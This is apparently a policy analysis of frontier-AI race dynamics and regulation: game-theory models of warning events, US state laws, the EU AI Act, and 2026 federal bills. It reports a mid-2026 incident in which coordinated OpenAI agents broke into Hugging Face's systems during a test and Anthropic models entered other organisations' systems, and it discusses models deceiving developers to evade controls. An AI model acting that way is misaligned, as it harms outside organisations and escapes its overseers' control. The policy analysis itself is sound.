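The model also treats a warning as news about how bad a disaster would be, but people are at least as likely to learn from an accident that these systems fail more often than they thought. That would lower π, the chance that a system is safe. π doesn't cancel out even in the original model, because an unsafe system brings no prize. If π falls from 80 to 40 percent in the example, the advantage of leading shrinks from 14 to 6. The effect is modest, since π would have to fall to 10 percent before the advantage disappeared.

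Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start from the opposite assumption, that two countries can avoid the shared loss if both hold back. Each chooses a steady pace or an accelerated one, and both suffer the loss if either accelerates. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of coming first. If both choose the steady pace, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 76 minus the shared loss. If the loss is 10, that leaves 66, so both accelerate. If the loss is 30, it leaves only 46, and mutual restraint becomes stable.

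In this model, a warning event that raised the perceived cost from 10 to 30 would make cooperation possible but not guarantee it. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, however high the perceived cost. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each side needs a way to verify what the other is doing. They add that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalled development, which would reduce the advantage of going fast.

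Other work on the race reaches similar conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that countries face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is better for both if each can trust the other. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models measures what governments believe about their rivals, which largely determines whether a warning would matter.

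Tan makes an exception for warnings severe enough to change the payoffs. After such a warning, governments might require developers to post a large deposit and forfeit it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. Or governments might agree to share the gains. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the follower would need about 48 percent of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. No country is likely to agree to that in the weeks after an accident unless negotiators have already worked out most of the terms.

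The argument is also much weaker for companies within one country, because a government can impose rules on all of them at once. A visible accident could lead to national rules fairly quickly even if it didn't slow the race between countries. Opponents of the rules could still appeal to fear of that race.

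## What governments did about frontier AI before and after the incidents of 2026

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had adopted binding rules on frontier AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July 2026. The US Congress still had adopted none by early December. These dates allow a rough test of whether governments waited for a visible event, and whether they chose the rules that cost developers least.

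### California's vetoed bill and its successor

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. He said of SB 1047, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state board would have overseen the models.

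In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in risky settings.

But SB 53 has the same limits. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and doesn't distinguish between risky and ordinary uses. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Newsom's objections to coverage therefore can't explain why he signed it. The biggest difference was that SB 53 required much less of developers. *The California Report*, which the Legislature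 cites, may also have persuaded him by recommending more transparency.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities of a serious danger.

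Most of these rules require disclosure, but developers must also follow their own frameworks. If a developer has promised to withhold any model above a certain level of danger and then releases one, the attorney general can sue the developer. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large and far less for the leading developers.

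SB 53 was stricter before legislators amended it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down.

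The narrower definition of an incident is a serious weakness in a law about latent risks. A developer has to report the theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. (The part of the law that protects employees also counts property damage from a theft.) The only one of the four kinds of reportable incident that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

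### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail.

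She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, which is why some accounts give that as the date of the law. The amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not let regulators halt a release.

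New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add further reporting requirements, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could in principle ask for reports on more kinds of incident without new legislation.

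Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), five days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay an independent third party to audit them every year, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill's engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids developers to make the audit fee depend on the findings. Auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework would make a dangerous model safe enough to release.

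The law firm Akerman calls Illinois's SB 315 "intentionally modest" and thinks its drafters were trying to avoid constitutional and political trouble. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Trade groups representing other technology companies objected that Illinois had no agreed standards for the audits it requires and no supply of qualified auditors. One group wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. The objection about standards and auditors is fair, though the 2028 start date leaves some time to develop both.

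### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk as well as document it. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written in April 2026, argues that neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specifies how much reduction is enough or how to measure it, so companies largely decide for themselves.

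Even so, the Act gives regulators more power than any of the state laws do. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in each of the three states. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

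| Rule | Main demands | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, California (vetoed) | Safety plans and a means of shutting models down | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Developers had to be able to shut down models they controlled |
| **SB 53**, California (in force January 2026) | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for firms above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No |
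| **RAISE Act**, New York (in force January 2027) | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | Same thresholds as California | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| **SB 315**, Illinois (in force January 2027, audits from 2028) | Much as in California, plus annual audits | Same thresholds as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Not on safety grounds |
| **EU AI Act** (model duties since August 2025) | Documentation, and reduction of systemic risk | General-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 operations | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Yes, since August 2026 |

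### Whether the cheaper rules passed

American states dropped most of the demanding provisions before a governor signed a law. California dropped the shutdown requirement, and New York dropped the ban on dangerous releases. What remained required little change from the leading developers, because most of them were already publishing safety frameworks. SB 53's findings cite this practice as a reason for the law, since not every company's reporting was consistent or detailed enough. Governments began similarly with CFCs, by restricting the uses that companies could most easily give up.

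The companies' positions fit this account too. Before SB 53 passed, an analysis for the California State Assembly listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, opposed it, and several business associations opposed it unless amended. Developers that already publish frameworks have little to lose from a law that makes their competitors do the same.

Illinois is a partial exception, because legislators approved audits almost unanimously even though audits cost developers more than publishing documents. The EU is a bigger exception, because its Act included a power to withdraw models before anyone had seen a catastrophe caused by AI. American legislators either removed such a power from their bills or never proposed one. Cost to developers may matter less where few of the leading developers are based, but this is a guess based on one case.

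The three state laws are also weaker evidence than they look, because New York and Illinois reused California's thresholds and much of its wording. The laws are closer to one decision that two other states copied than to three independent ones. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, which gave the states a practical reason to keep their rules compatible.

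### The incidents of the summer

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the break-in to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hundreds of agents had coordinated during a test and then entered Hugging Face's systems. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into other organisations' systems during tests.

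The known victims were organisations, and no deaths or injuries were reported. The incidents made visible the danger that AI agents can attack outsiders without anyone telling them to. Mass-casualty misuse remained a latent risk. Loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it also remained latent, because the developers were able to stop these agents.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force in July, and it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody had died or been injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Its deception category might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but the state would also have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The amendments that made SB 53 easier to pass left this gap, and a real incident exposed it within a year.

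### The June draft and the July bills

On 4 June 2026, before the break-in, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. The full draft would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved bills containing much of the draft in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

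The sponsors put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. The drafting date on the printed text is 22 July, two days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. Nobody could have written the whole bill in two days, though a sponsor could have added or strengthened a clause. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, used the incident to argue for the bill, saying in the announcement that it was the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The incident gave the sponsors a new argument for a bill they had already largely written, as thalidomide did for American drug reformers in 1962.

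The FRONTIER Act would go well beyond the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo annual audits.
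- Developers that had spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

The spending test closes a gap in the state laws. A start-up that had trained a frontier model, spent $3 billion over three years and earned only $200 million would be exempt from most of California's duties but subject to the bill's second-tier duties. The bill also requires any loss of control or theft of model weights to be reported, whether or not anyone is injured. It would very likely have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

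The licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This is harder to judge than whether a company has kept its promises, and competent verifiers could easily disagree. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, had already proposed a similar system, in which the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits.

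The most important difference is that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that reached the same conclusion would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

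This would let the government act before anyone was hurt, and the time limits and the burden of proof on the Secretary are sensible protections against misuse. But the trigger is vague. The bill defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending", and sets no test result or other measurement for deciding whether a risk qualifies. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model after one worrying evaluation or ignore several.

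The bill's thresholds are also easier to loosen than to tighten. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the official in charge raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the rules to cover them. The bill does count computation used in later training as well as pretraining, which partly fixes the weakness Caputo identified in older thresholds.

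Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, Crowell & Moring report. Such an order would therefore come later than one under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would still have to build the shutdown mechanism before any incident, which revives the requirement that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

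### New proposals from September

Most of the really new proposals came in September, partly because Congress is normally away in August. In early September, a researcher also resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and several company leaders called for a slower pace. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes bipartisan concern rising sharply after the resignation. The researcher was warning about future harm, so Congress was not responding only to harm that was already visible.

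On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. According to Crowell & Moring, it would also pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Six days later, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in. Their bill would direct a federal standards agency to write guidance on tracking and controlling AI agents. Other bills would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers or operators. Senator Mark Warner and two other Democrats introduced a bill on risk management, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in.

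On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said that legislation on AI could not be rushed. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would have internal and external auditors assess safety. A company that broke the accord would face no penalty, whereas one that skipped an audit in Illinois after 2027 could be fined.

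| Date in 2026 | Step | In motion before the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Yes |
| 6 July | Illinois governor signs SB 315 | Yes |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Mostly, since it grew out of the June draft |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear, though the idea was in SB 1047 |
| August | EU enforcement powers begin | Yes, on a date fixed in 2024 |
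| 3 September | Proposed ban on superintelligent AI | New as a bill |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | New, and its sponsors cited the break-in |
| 29 September | White House accord | New, but voluntary |
| November | Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act | The changes are new |

### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control in January 2027. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

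These majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote.

Meanwhile, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas should become law. Legislators had not settled whether federal rules should replace state ones.

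### Which condition best fits the record

Of the conditions examined so far, a light burden on regulated companies fits the American record best. California adopted a disclosure rule after rejecting a bill with liability and shutdown requirements. New York passed a ban on dangerous releases and then removed it. After the break-in, the federal measure that companies accepted was a voluntary accord, while the bills that could stop a model were not enacted. Governors, legislators and a president who disagreed about AI all ended up with measures that let development continue.

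The record on frontier AI fits poorly with the claim that regulation has to follow a visible event. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, before any of the catastrophes it concerns had occurred, and the EU had acted even earlier. The evidence from 2026 is less clear, because there was already cause for alarm before the break-in. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit serious security flaws, and Just Security soon called for a power to pause dangerous releases. Anthropic's announcement may have influenced the June draft, though nobody had to be hurt first.

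The narrower claim that American politicians will impose expensive restrictions on frontier AI only after a serious visible harm is still plausible. The incidents of 2026 were too mild to test it properly, and by early December less than five months had passed since the break-in. Even the 1962 drug law, which passed soon after the thalidomide news, followed years of hearings. The incidents did change what legislators were willing to propose, but nobody could yet tell whether they would change what Congress enacts.

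Public opinion doesn't explain the timing well either. Most Americans already wanted a careful approach in 2025, and nearly all of the bills came before the elections. The coming elections may have encouraged politicians to announce proposals in September, but announcing a bill is much easier than passing one.

### Pre-emption and competition with China

Federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI, rather than the cost of the rules to developers, might explain some of this record. State legislators may have kept their laws modest to avoid a fight. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Federal pressure may have worked in Colorado,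 which passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect, after Elon Musk's company xAI had sued and the federal government had joined the case. Akerman notes that the governor had doubts from the start, so the state might have retreated anyway.

Federal pre-emption is a weak explanation for why California softened SB 53, because Newsom had signed the softened bill more than two months before the order. It is a more plausible explanation in New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, on condition that legislators weaken it. But Illinois legislators knew about the order and still added audits, which suggests that federal pressure limited what states did but didn't fully determine it.

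Pre-emption may also have pushed Congress towards acting. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that state laws make a federal one more likely, and companies generally prefer one set of rules to several. In his announcement, Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act partly as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. On this reading, the June draft was a response to the states more than to any danger from AI. That would also explain why a Republican who favoured light regulation sponsored a bill with emergency powers. Trahan's rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte's reluctance to sign on to it fits this explanation, but he may instead object to the new duties it adds.

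Competition with China is harder to separate from cost as an explanation. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo said competition with China was the argument he heard against safety rules. A president who fears losing a race will accept a disclosure rule much more readily than a power to stop models, because disclosure barely slows anyone down. An industry that wants to protect its revenue has the same preference, so both explanations predict the same laws.

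Chip exports are a better test of whether Congress mainly protects industry or mainly fears China. Restricting sales to China costs Nvidia money but is meant to slow a rival, so a Congress that mainly protected industry would resist it and one that mainly feared China would support it. In November, after a scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to its Chinese sales, the House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. No bill on the safety of AI models had comparable support. This suggests that fear of China influences Congress separately from the wish to protect industry. However, it took a visible event to bring the chip restrictions forward, and Nvidia's customers include AI developers that would gain from weaker Chinese competition.
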